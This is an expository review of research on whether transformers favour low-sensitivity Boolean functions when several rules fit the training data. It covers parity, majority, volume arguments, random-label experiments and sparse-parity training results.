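# Do transformers prefer low-sensitivity rules? Evidence from Boolean tasks that more than one rule fits

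## Sensitivity, and tasks that two rules fit equally well

The sensitivity of a Boolean function is the number of input bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. Proofs and experiments since 2022 indicate that transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, favour low-sensitivity functions and have trouble with high-sensitivity ones. However, training data seldom single out one function, because two rules can match every training example and still give different answers on inputs that the data leave out. When two rules fit equally well, which one does a transformer adopt, and does sensitivity predict it?

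The answer bears on a common argument about machine learning, that training selects the simpler of the rules that fit the data or, in a system that pursues goals, the simpler of the goals. This argument makes no predictions until someone specifies a measure of simplicity, because different measures rank the same rules differently. For example, parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A machine with two internal states can compute it by switching state each time it reads a 1. If only four chosen positions out of forty count, the machine needs more states because it must also track its position in the string. Parity over the whole string is therefore simpler by number of states, but parity over four positions is simpler by sensitivity, because only four bits can change the answer instead of forty. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse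 Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) draws this contrast in state counts. It also notes that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes them), but that the converse does not always hold.

Sensitivity is easier to compute than program length, which no algorithm can compute in general. One can compute sensitivity exactly for short inputs and estimate it well from a sample of strings for longer ones. But whether it is the right measure is disputed. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is hard to extend to the real-valued functions of deep learning, and that it matches the behaviour of large language models poorly because the first and last tokens have the most influence in those models.

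### Boolean functions and the networks that learn them

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Writing the bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1 makes the algebra easier. Parity is then the product of the bits, since each −1 reverses the sign once. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n bits, which is 16 for two bits and more than four billion for five. Boolean functions make good test cases because, when n is small, an experimenter can run a trained network on every possible input and see exactly which function it computes.

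The transformers in these experiments are classifiers, small by the standards of language models. The network turns each bit into a vector and adds a vector that encodes the bit's position. In each layer, attention replaces the vector at each position with a combination of that vector and a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, where the weights sum to one and depend on the vectors. A small feed-forward network processes the result, and layer normalisation rescales it. After the last layer, the classifier takes the vector at one position, often that of an extra symbol added to the string, and converts it into a single number that determines the class. Because attention averages over the whole string, flipping one bit tends to shift the average only slightly when the string is long.

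The usual comparison is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the string one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state from each step to the next. This design suits parity well, because one stored bit is enough to compute it. If an LSTM and a transformer are trained on the same examples but learn different functions, the data alone cannot explain the difference.

### Counting the flips that matter

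Write x⊕i for the string x with its i-th bit flipped. The sensitivity of a function f at the input x is

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x⊕i) ≠ f(x).

Average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all 2ⁿ inputs:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(f, x).

In his textbook on Boolean functions, O'Donnell (2021) calls the same quantity total influence. The influence of a bit is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random input, and total influence is the sum of the influences of all n bits. The two definitions agree because they count the same flips in a different order, and the second is often easier to calculate.

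A transformer's raw output is a real number, so some authors use a definition of sensitivity that does not assume two output values. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define sensitivity at x by flipping each bit of x separately, summing the squared changes in output, and dividing by 4. When the outputs are +1 and −1, this equals the ordinary count of bits whose flip changes the output, because each such flip changes it by 2 and so adds 2²/4 = 1.

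Normalised sensitivity is as(f)/n. It equals the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a randomly chosen input changes the output, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can be compared across input lengths. For a function picked at random from all Boolean functions, it is near 1/2, because each neighbouring input has an even chance of having the other label.

Because an average doesn't show how sensitivity varies across inputs, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use the whole sensitivity profile in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. The profile is the list (K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ), where Kⱼ is the number of inputs whose sensitivity is exactly j. The average sensitivity is the sum of j·Kⱼ divided by 2ⁿ. Minimum sensitivity is the smallest value of s(f, x) over all inputs. It is above zero only if every input has at least one bit whose flip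 changes the answer.

Five functions recur throughout the experiments, and their average sensitivities are easy to derive.

For parity, flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so the average sensitivity is n, the highest possible value. PARITY(n,k), the parity of k chosen bits out of n, has average sensitivity k because only flips of the chosen bits change the output, and they always do. This is the maximum for a sparse function, or k-junta, whose output depends on at most k bits. A function that copies one bit has average sensitivity 1.

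For majority with n odd, a given bit decides the vote only when the other n−1 bits split evenly, and for large n the probability of this is close to √(2/(πn)). Summing over all n bits gives an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π), or roughly 8 when n is 101. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) also derives this figure another way. The average sensitivity of majority equals the expected winning margin, and by the central limit theorem that margin is about √n times √(2/π), the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable.

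Majority's sensitivity is also very unevenly spread. Most inputs have a clear winner and a sensitivity of zero, while Kövér and colleagues calculate that an input with a margin of one vote has a sensitivity of about n/2. Hahn and Rofin give n for such close votes, which is too high because only flipping a vote on the winning side can change the result.

The AND function returns +1 only if all its inputs are +1. Flipping a given bit changes the output only when the other n−1 bits are all +1, which happens for one in every 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. The average sensitivity is therefore n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is practically zero at n = 40.

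For five bits the full figures are as follows.

| Function of five bits | Average sensitivity | Normalised | Profile | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | 1 | all 32 inputs at 5 | 5 |
| PARITY(5,3) | 3 | 0.6 | all 32 inputs at 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 1.875 | 0.375 | 12 inputs at 0, 20 at 3 | 0 |
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 0.2 | all 32 inputs at 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 26 inputs at 0, 5 at 1, 1 at 5 | 0 |

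The copied bit has a lower average sensitivity than majority but a higher minimum. "The less sensitive rule" is therefore ambiguous for some pairs of rules, and anyone making a prediction has to specify which statistic they are using.

AND has a low average sensitivity because it gives the same answer on almost all inputs. A function that returns each label on exactly half of the inputs has an average sensitivity of at least 1, with equality only when the function copies or negates a single input bit. This follows from the Poincaré inequality, which O'Donnell derives from the expansion described next.

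### Degree and the Fourier expansion

The main rival to sensitivity as a measure of simplicity is degree. Any Boolean function of bits valued +1 and −1 can take the form of a polynomial in which no bit appears squared, and it has only one such polynomial, its Fourier expansion:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · x_S.

Here S runs over all subsets of the n positions, and x_S is the product of the bits in S, which is their parity. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·x_S over all inputs, so it measures how well f correlates with that parity. If f outputs only +1 and −1, the squared coefficients sum to 1. The degree of f is the size of the largest S with a nonzero coefficient.

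Majority on three bits, for instance, has the expansion

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so its degree is 3. Parity on n bits consists of a single term, the product of all n bits, with coefficient 1.

One identity connects this expansion to sensitivity:

as(f) = Σ_S |S| · f̂(S)²,

where |S| is the number of positions in S. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every term that contains xᵢ and leaves the other terms alone, and the influence of bit i turns out to be the sum of the squared coefficients on the sets that contain i. Adding up the influences of all the bits counts each set S once for every member, hence the factor |S|. On majority of three bits the identity gives 3 · ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5. Direct counting agrees: each of the three bits is decisive half of the time.

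Average sensitivity is therefore a weighted mean of the sizes of the terms, while degree is the size of the largest term, however small its coefficient. The mean cannot exceed the maximum, so a function of low degree always has low average sensitivity. But a function of low average sensitivity can have high degree. AND, for example, has an average sensitivity close to that of a constant function, but its degree is n, the same as that of parity, because its expansion includes the product of all n bits with the small coefficient 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Degree is more closely related to maximum sensitivity than to average sensitivity. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that some input must have a sensitivity of at least the square root of the degree.

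### The smallest competing pair

Two different rules can fit the same training data even when each input has only two bits. Suppose the training data contain three of the four possible inputs, with (−1, −1) held out.

| x₁ | x₂ | Product of the two bits | +1 only if both are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (withheld) | +1 | −1 |

Both rules fit the three training rows perfectly, so they have the same training loss. The experimenter finds out which rule a network has learned by testing it on (−1, −1).

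The product rule is parity on two bits and has sensitivity 2 on every row. The other rule, AND, has sensitivity 2 at (+1, +1), 1 on each mixed row and 0 at (−1, −1), for an average of 1. A preference for low average sensitivity therefore predicts AND's answer, −1, on the withheld input.

The difference between the two averages comes entirely from the withheld row. Both rules change their output between (+1, +1) and each of its two neighbours. On the two flips that lead into (−1, −1), the product rule changes its output both times and AND never does. Adopting the less sensitive rule here means giving the unseen input the same label as its neighbours.

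Degree on its own does not separate the pair. The AND rule expands to

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂,

which has degree 2, as does the single term x₁x₂ of the product rule. They differ in how much weight they place on that top term: all of it for the product, a quarter for AND. A measure that breaks ties in degree by this weight makes the same prediction as average sensitivity. (If the network's output may be any real number, a degree-one polynomial, x₁ + x₂ − 1, also fits the three training rows, and it returns −3 on the fourth.)

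A network would also output −1 if it defaulted to the more common training label, since two of the three are −1, or if it copied the label of the nearest training example. An answer of −1 would therefore be consistent with a preference for low sensitivity but wouldn't show that sensitivity was the cause. Larger tasks let an experimenter distinguish these explanations, for example by balancing the labels.

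When m inputs are withheld from training, 2^m Boolean functions fit the data. That is exactly two functions when one input is withheld, but an enormous number when the training strings have a realistic length. The "two rules" in an experiment on a larger task are the two that the experimenter finds natural, and a network may learn neither.

### Three claims about sensitivity

Researchers often say that transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

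The volume claim concerns networks before training. A transformer with randomly drawn parameters tends to compute a low-sensitivity function, so low-sensitivity functions fill more of the parameter space. Bhattamishra and colleagues support this claim with experiments, and Kövér and colleagues prove a version of it for long inputs.

The difficulty claim is that high-sensitivity functions are harder to learn, and parity over a long string is the standard example. To test the claim, the experimenter picks a single target function, labels the examples with it and checks whether the network learns it.

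The selection claim is that when two rules both fit the training data, a transformer learns the less sensitive one. Only this claim directly addresses which rule the transformer learns, and the evidence for the other two claims is indirectly relevant to it.

Researchers move freely between these claims. Kövér and colleagues call a class of functions unlearnable because randomly drawn parameters almost never compute them. They are inferring difficulty of learning from volume in parameter space. Hahn and Rofin give the same explanation for transformers' trouble with parity and their tendency to generalise towards low sensitivity. In their account, parameters that compute a highly sensitive function are isolated points, so a slight perturbation changes the function. A common cause is plausible, but each effect still needs its own evidence. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers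 have a low-sensitivity bias and learn sparse functions well, but they caution that the bias does not directly explain this success.

Difficulty could determine which of two rules a transformer learns if one were so hard that training never reached it. It might also matter because the network may learn the easier rule first, and once that rule fits every example, the training loss does little to push the network toward another. But if a transformer readily learns either rule when that rule is the only target, the difficulty claim doesn't clearly predict which one it will learn when both fit.

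Bhattamishra and colleagues set out the most explicit argument from volume to selection, and it uses Bayes' rule. Let P(f) be the probability that random parameters compute the function f, and let D be the training data. Now imagine "training" by drawing random parameters again and again until the network fits all of D. The probability of ending with f is

P(f | D) = P(D | f) · P(f) / P(D).

The term P(D | f) is 1 for every function that fits the data and 0 for every other, and P(D) is the same for all of them. For two fitting rules f and g this leaves

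P(f | D) / P(g | D) = P(f) / P(g).

The data drop out, and the rule that fills more of the parameter space wins in proportion to its volume.

Real training adjusts parameters step by step instead of drawing them at random, so the argument holds only if the two procedures reach the same functions with similar frequency. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite work by Mingard and others that found this roughly true across a range of networks and data sets, and they conclude only that training "could be" biased towards low sensitivity as well.

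The argument also requires the less sensitive of the two rules to have the larger volume, which a general tilt towards low sensitivity does not guarantee for every pair. For example, Kövér and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the parameters that compute the copied bit ("return the first bit") at every length have zero volume, even though that function's average sensitivity is only 1. They conjecture that majority, whose average sensitivity grows with the square root of the length, keeps a positive volume. If they are right, volume would favour majority over the copied bit on long enough strings, despite majority's higher average sensitivity. Their transformers learned both functions reliably at moderate lengths, so experiments are still needed to show which one a transformer would adopt when both fit the data.

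## Untrained transformers and transformers fitted to random labels

Even an untrained transformer computes a Boolean function, so it is easy to test the volume claim by drawing the parameters at random many times and measuring the sensitivity of each resulting function. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this for transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, chiefly LSTMs.

Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the parameters in four ways. In the uniform scheme, each parameter is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10. In the Gaussian scheme, the parameters follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The other two schemes are versions of Xavier initialisation, a common way to set weights before training that gives wider networks smaller weights. Its normal version uses a standard deviation of 1/√d for a network of width d. At width 256 that is 1/16, which is 160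 times smaller than in the Gaussian scheme. They drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration. They tried string lengths from 5 to 200 and report most results for length 20, where they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings.

With uniform or Gaussian weights, the transformers cluster near a normalised sensitivity of zero, while the LSTMs tend to be well above them. With Xavier weights, both architectures have low sensitivity, and the transformers are only somewhat lower. The large gap therefore appears at weight scales that people rarely use to start training.

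For comparison, nearly all Boolean functions of 20 bits have a normalised sensitivity within 0.001 of 1/2. The random LSTMs also fall below 1/2, so the bias towards low sensitivity is not unique to transformers, although it is stronger in them.

Kövér and colleagues ask whether such results could arise simply because there are more low-sensitivity functions than high-sensitivity ones. The two kinds are equally numerous, which rules this out. Multiplying any function by the parity of the whole string changes its sensitivity at each input from s to n − s, because the bits whose flip used to change the output no longer do, and all the other bits now do. This pairs the functions off, so exactly as many have a normalised sensitivity of 0.9 as have 0.1. Kövér and colleagues use a different calculation. In a uniformly random function, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of having zero sensitivity,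 so the function has one such input on average and at least one with a probability of about 0.63. They prove that, for long enough strings, a random transformer has such inputs with probability 1.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for parity on strings of five bits. Among 10 million small LSTMs with weights drawn uniformly at random, about one in 30,000 computed parity, more than 60,000 times the rate among Boolean functions picked at random. None of 10 million transformers did, which puts their rate below roughly one in three million, about a hundredth of the LSTMs' rate. This doesn't show that parity is rarer among transformers than among Boolean functions generally, because 10 million functions picked at random would almost certainly not include it either.

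A sensitivity very close to zero may also simply mean that the network gives the same answer to almost every input. By the Poincaré inequality, a Boolean function with an average sensitivity of 0.2 must return the same label on at least 94% of inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that label imbalance and sensitivity were correlated in 200,000 random networks on strings of length 7. Parity, the copied bit and majority are all far from constant, so a bias towards near-constant functions does not predict which of these rules a transformer would prefer.

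Kövér and colleagues repeated the transformer half of the experiment in 2026 on strings of length 100. They drew 500 transformers for each of four schemes, with two to six layers and widths from 16 to 1,024. The weights were smaller than in the original experiment, with the uniform scheme ranging from −1 to 1 and the Gaussian having a standard deviation of 1. Under every scheme, the great majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero. This extends the finding to longer strings and more ordinary weights, but the experiment included no recurrent networks, so it cannot confirm the gap between architectures.

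It is not entirely clear why random transformers behave this way. When Bhattamishra and colleagues inspected the attention weights, they found that their random transformers resembled "hard-attention" transformers, in which each position attends to a single position instead of averaging over many. Such transformers can compute only what circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can compute, and these functions have low average sensitivity. A different explanation is that flipping one bit barely shifts an average over a long string. Large initial weights tend to concentrate attention and small ones tend to spread it, so the first explanation may hold for some initialization schemes and the second for others.

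The size of the network and the length of the string also matter. Under the uniform scheme, normalised sensitivity changed as follows.

| Change | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | rises | rises |
| Greater width | falls | little change |
| Longer strings | falls | stays high up to length 200 |

Depth has a modest effect compared with architecture. Even 12-layer transformers had a much stronger bias towards low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks.

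### From random networks to trained ones

These results apply to trained networks under the Bayesian argument only if training finds each rule that fits the training data about as often as drawing parameters at random would. In that case, the odds of learning rule f rather than rule g, when both fit, are P(f)/P(g), the ratio of their shares of parameter space. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2018, mostly on networks other than transformers.

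In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis trained networks on examples of a Boolean function with two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. They compared how often training reached each function that fit the examples with an estimate of how often random drawing would. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter, though the paper also discusses possible signs that SGD sometimes departs from random drawing.

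Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to standard data sets such as film reviews and images of handwritten digits. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each one once it fitted the training set, and recorded its labels on a fixed test set. They counted networks with identical test labels as the same function. They estimated the results of random drawing with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly in the limit of infinite width. The functions' probabilities under training and under random drawing were closely correlated for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, and for several optimisers. They do not list transformers among their architectures.

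The agreement is impressive because the functions' probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. On that scale, however, an error of a factor of two is hardly visible, and it could still change which of two rules training finds more often. Suppose f fills three times as much of the parameter space as g. If training reaches f half as often as its volume implies and g twice as often, the odds shift from 3 to 1 in favour of f to 4 to 3 in favour of g. Mingard and colleagues report smaller, "second order" differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings. Volume is therefore a more reliable guide when two rules differ enormously in volume than when they are close.

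Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think the literal version, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is "likely false" for real networks. A weaker version, in which training reaches each low-loss region in proportion to its volume but does not sample evenly within it, seems reasonable to them. In support, they estimated the volume of parameter space around a trained network that leaves its behaviour nearly unchanged, and found that this volume was smaller for networks that had overfitted. They also suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam may weaken the effect of volume, because they partly correct for how unevenly parameters map to functions. This matters here because transformers on Boolean tasks are usually trained with Adam or a close variant of it. But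 Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between Adam and other optimisers, so the effect may be small.

Two other papers find cases in which volume alone does not explain good generalisation. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares networks trained with SGD to randomly sampled ones. In wider networks, SGD found solutions that separated the classes by larger margins and generalised significantly better, an advantage that comes from the optimiser. Greater depth harmed both kinds of network in a similar way, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar division for matrix factorisation, a simplified setting theorists use in place of full neural networks. Volume alone leads to good generalisation when the network is deep relative to its width, but gradient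 descent is needed when it is wide relative to its depth. The transformers in Boolean experiments are usually far wider than they are deep, although a theorem about matrix factorisation does not directly apply to attention.

The amount of training data may also matter. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds, across three architectures and two data sets, that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. On this account, the optimiser contributes most when data are scarce, and volume matters more as the training set grows. The implication for two rules that agree on the whole seen domain is unclear, because more examples from that domain cannot distinguish between them.

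Kövér and colleagues apply the Bayesian step to their theorem about random transformers on long strings, which gives zero volume to any function that has no input of zero sensitivity at any length. A function with zero prior volume still has zero probability after Bayes' rule is applied, whatever the data. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, and their result applies only to sufficiently long strings. It also cannot rank two rules that both have zero volume in the theorem, such as parity over the whole string and the copied bit, because the ratio P(f)/P(g) is then zero divided by zero. Comparing such rules by volume would require measuring their shares at a fixed length, and the search for five-bit parity suggests how difficult that is for transformers.

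### Labels that follow no rule

Experiments with random labels avoid the Bayesian assumption because they examine the functions that trained networks compute. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of length 40 and gave each one of two labels with equal probability. They made 20 such data sets and ran each architecture 100 times. The transformers and LSTMs had similar numbers of parameters and started from Xavier weights. The researchers trained each network until it labelled every training string correctly, and estimated its sensitivity after each pass through the data.

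Randomly labelled data has no underlying rule, and a vast number of functions fit it. The training set fixes the labels of only 1,000 of the roughly 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. The chance that any pair among those 1,000 strings differs in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000, so the training labels barely constrain sensitivity. For example, a function that returns one label everywhere except at the memorised exceptions fits the data perfectly and has an average sensitivity of practically zero, while parity with its own list of exceptions fits equally well and has a normalised sensitivity of practically 1.

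Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures but ended much lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs. The same difference appeared at convergence in a separate measurement on 15 data sets, with 100 trained models for each. The labels could be fitted by functions of almost any sensitivity, so the difference must come from the networks and how they train. This is the most direct evidence so far that training a transformer, rather than just drawing its weights at random, favours less sensitive functions than training an LSTM does.

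However, the transformers do not simply minimise sensitivity. The least sensitive fit is the nearly constant function with memorised exceptions, and training towards it should not make a network steadily more sensitive. The rise fits better with a network that learns less sensitive functions first and stops once it has fitted every example. Such a network would end at low sensitivity even if volume had no effect. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the one based on volume.

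The sensitivity of untrained networks also does not explain the gap between trained transformers and LSTMs on its own. With Xavier weights, the two architectures have similarly low sensitivity before training, but their sensitivities differ widely after training from such weights. This does not contradict the Bayesian argument, which concerns only random networks that fit the data. Almost no random network would fit 1,000 random labels, so the untrained networks measured are almost certainly not the ones the argument concerns.

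Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on random labels for 10,000 strings of length 40, and report that the bias towards low sensitivity persists after training. Some of their randomly chosen configurations could not fit the labels, and the sensitivity of those models clustered around zero. Including them in the pooled results therefore makes transformers look less sensitive than the successful fits alone would.

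The contrast with LSTMs was also absent on natural text. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and measured sensitivity by replacing one word at a time with random words and recording how the prediction changed. Sensitivity again rose during training in both, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Natural text, unlike coin tosses, has a pattern that both architectures can learn, so their own preferences may have less effect on the result.

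### Completing part of a truth table

Hahn and Rofin used ten-bit strings, of which there are only 1,024, so they could check every input. They generated random Boolean functions on these strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the inputs, and had each transformer label all 1,024. They then compared the average sensitivity of the resulting truth table with that of the original function. A random function of ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, and filling in the missing labels by coin toss would leave it at about 5.

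The transformers' completions had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, and the difference was larger when there were fewer training examples. This is partly because a training set of 512 inputs contains about a quarter of all pairs of neighbouring strings, and roughly half of those pairs have different labels. A transformer that fits the data must reproduce those differences. With 128 training inputs, only about one pair in 64 is in the training set, so the transformer's tendencies determine much more of the table.

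Hahn and Rofin then tested whether the completions also correspond to flatter solutions, whose loss rises little when the parameters change slightly. They trained new transformers on the complete truth table of either the original function or the first transformer's completion of it. They averaged the results over ten random functions, ten training sets for each function and training size, and five new transformers for each completion. The transformers fitted to the completions had lower sharpness, meaning flatter solutions, than those fitted to the original functions. This held even when Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness only on the original training inputs, where both functions have the same labels.

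That last comparison is close to a test of which of two fitting rules a transformer learns. The original function and the completion agree on every training example, and the completion, which the transformer produced, is less sensitive and has the flatter solution. But the transformer was never likely to learn the original function, because with 512 inputs withheld, 2⁵¹² functions fit the training data, and nothing in the data favored the original. The result is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's suggestion that training selects flat solutions and thereby low sensitivity. It does not show which causes the other, because flatness and low sensitivity occur together in the completions.

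All of the random-label experiments have the same difficulty as evidence for the selection claim. They show what kind of function a transformer tends to adopt among a vast number of candidates, most of which have a normalised sensitivity near 1/2. The rules that people usually want to compare are both far below that. On strings of 41 bits, a typical random function has an average sensitivity of 20.5, whereas PARITY(41,4) has 4 and majority has about 5, so a transformer that tends to end well below 20.5 could choose either rule. Random labels also force a network to memorise, while a training set that fits two named rules gives it at least two compact alternatives to memorising.

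## Training on a single target: parities and majorities

Training a network on a single target tests the difficulty claim, that high-sensitivity functions are harder to learn. If average sensitivity determined difficulty, transformers would learn every low-sensitivity function easily and struggle only as sensitivity rose. Sparse functions and full parity fit this pattern fairly well, but majority does not.

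### Sparse functions and full parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on PARITY(40,4), which has a normalised sensitivity of 0.1, and on parity over all 40 bits, which has the maximum of 1. They used five data sets, each with 30,000 random strings for training and 10,000 for validation. They tuned the size and learning rate of both architectures extensively and reported the best accuracy on unseen strings.

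Each architecture failed on the task the other learned. The transformers learned PARITY(40,4) and generalised well, but they struggled to fit even the training strings for full parity. The LSTMs learned full parity easily under a wide range of settings. On PARITY(40,4), they labelled every training string correctly but scored about 50% on new ones, no better than guessing. The functions they learned were also more sensitive than the target. Stronger regularisation (dropout and a penalty on large weights) only slowed the overfitting, and beyond a certain strength it stopped the LSTMs from fitting the training data.

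Another experiment, "Mixed Parity", put both tasks in one data set. If the first of a string's 30 bits is 1, the label is the parity of all the bits. If it is 0, the label is the parity of four chosen bits. After training on 15,000 strings, the LSTMs scored nearly 100% on new full-parity strings and 50% on new sparse-parity strings. The transformers did the reverse. Their training accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score expected from applying the correct rule to half of the strings and guessing on the rest. The LSTMs reached 100% in training, so they must have memorised the sparse half.

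Bhattamishra and colleagues also flipped some of the training labels at random and left the validation labels correct. With 5% to 20% of the labels flipped, transformers still reached perfect validation accuracy on sparse parities. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, for example 90% when 10% were flipped. Some runs began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. The LSTMs fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones and stayed at chance on new strings.

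Average sensitivity cannot explain why the transformers did not fit the wrong labels, because memorised exceptions barely affect it, as with random labels. A function can fit the noisy data perfectly by computing the sparse parity everywhere except on the roughly 3,000 strings mislabelled by the 10% noise, and its average sensitivity is still almost exactly 4.

The same contrast appeared on other sparse functions with noisy labels.

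| Target | String lengths | Labels flipped | Transformers, new strings | LSTMs, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 chosen bits | 50 to 200 | 10–30% | near-perfect | below 75% at the longer lengths |
| Copy of one bit | 100 to 700 | 10–30% | near-perfect | below 75% at the longer lengths |
| Random function of 5 chosen bits | 50 | 10% | perfect on all 10 data sets | mostly below 75% |

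The LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy on the majority and copying tasks. Copying one bit is a very simple rule, so they presumably failed on long strings because they had to find that bit and retain it over hundreds of steps.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers could learn every function of three bits on strings of length 50 with 10% label noise, but could not generalise well when five bits out of 100 were relevant. That failure must concern harder functions such as sparse parity, since the transformers did learn the majority of five bits at that length. For PARITY(40,4), 2,500 training strings could be enough, but with 1,000 every run overfitted.

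One of their negative results suggests that low sensitivity is not the main reason for the transformers' success. They inserted a third symbol at random places in the strings, so the lengths varied. The symbol doesn't affect the label, which is still the parity or majority of five chosen bits, so informally the task is no more sensitive than before. But the transformers' advantage largely disappeared. Both architectures learned the parity version on strings shorter than about 40 symbols and the majority version on strings shorter than about 100, and both failed on longer ones. Transformers did better only when the lengths varied very little. In the fixed-length tasks the relevant bits always occupy the same positions, so attention can pick them out by their position vectors. The extra symbols shift the bits around, so the network has to count to find them.

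### Results at length 100

Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of length 100, with randomly chosen model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates. Every model trained on majority or on copying the first bit learned its target perfectly. These models also had the correct sensitivity profiles, with sensitivity clustered at 1 for the copied bit and at 0 and about 50 for majority. The models trained on full parity became more sensitive on some strings, but they never reached the correct profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100.

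They also trained on parities and majorities of 5, 10, 20 and 50 chosen bits, with ten different functions of each kind and size. They report that the results mirror those for the full functions, which implies that the transformers learned the sparse majorities and failed on the sparse parities. This agrees with Bhattamishra and colleagues, who report the same failure on parities with five relevant bits out of 100.

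However, the training procedure may have made parity look harder than it is. Kövér and colleagues stopped a run after ten passes through the data without improvement. With their batch sizes of 128 to 4,096, ten passes take about 30 to 800 steps, but a transformer can need thousands of steps before its accuracy on a sparse parity begins to rise.

### A long plateau, then a sudden rise

When a transformer learns a sparse parity, its accuracy typically stays near 50% for most of training and then climbs to nearly 100% within a small number of steps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found such curves in transformers and in several kinds of feedforward network, which have neither attention nor recurrence. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw the same pattern when LSTMs learned full parity, so the pattern is not specific to transformers.

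Bhattamishra and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on PARITY(40,4), with 500 strings in each batch. More than 75 of 100 runs generalised well in fewer than 20,000 steps. On small training sets, training accuracy started to rise while validation accuracy remained at chance. Validation accuracy caught up later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Barak and colleagues argue that the plateau is not a random search for the right bits, although it looks like one. They measured the time to success over a million runs, and none succeeded near the start, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed early by luck. Runs that began with the same weights but used different training strings also took similar amounts of time.

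Their analysis of feedforward networks shows that training makes steady progress during the plateau. At the start, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on a bit depends on the product of the label and that bit. For a parity of k bits, the label is the product of the k relevant bits. Multiplying it by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k−1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k+1 bits. The shorter product tends to correlate more strongly with the unit's response, so the gradient is larger for the relevant bits. Over many steps, the weights on those bits separate from the rest, but accuracy hardly changes until the gap is wide.

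### Can small transformers learn PARITY(20,4)?

Because of the plateau, a run that stops too early looks the same as one that could never succeed. This may help explain a disagreement about how hard sparse parity is for transformers. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training on inputs with flipped bits, describes PARITY(20,4) as near the limit of what small transformers can learn. It attributes this observation to Bhattamishra and colleagues, but they report success on inputs twice as long and found that even LSTMs learn PARITY(20,4).

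But the remark also fits Peters and colleagues' own experiments, where each run on PARITY(20,4) either learned the function or failed completely. The two sets of experiments differed in several ways.

| | Bhattamishra and colleagues, PARITY(40,4) | Peters and colleagues, PARITY(20,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Training strings | 30,000, though 2,500 could be enough | 5,000 |
| Model size | at least 131,000 parameters in the step-counting runs (arithmetic, from two layers of width 128) | median of 32,514 parameters |
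| Training length | fewer than 20,000 steps in most runs | at most 1,000 passes, ending after 300 without improvement |
| Result reported | best accuracy after tuning | share of 300 runs that succeeded, with settings drawn at random |

The amount of data is unlikely to be the cause, because half as many strings were enough for the longer task. Model size could matter, although the two groups searched similar ranges of width and depth. Training length could also matter. If Peters and colleagues used batches of 500, 300 passes through 5,000 strings would be only 3,000 steps, which could be too few for a run to leave its plateau and succeed.

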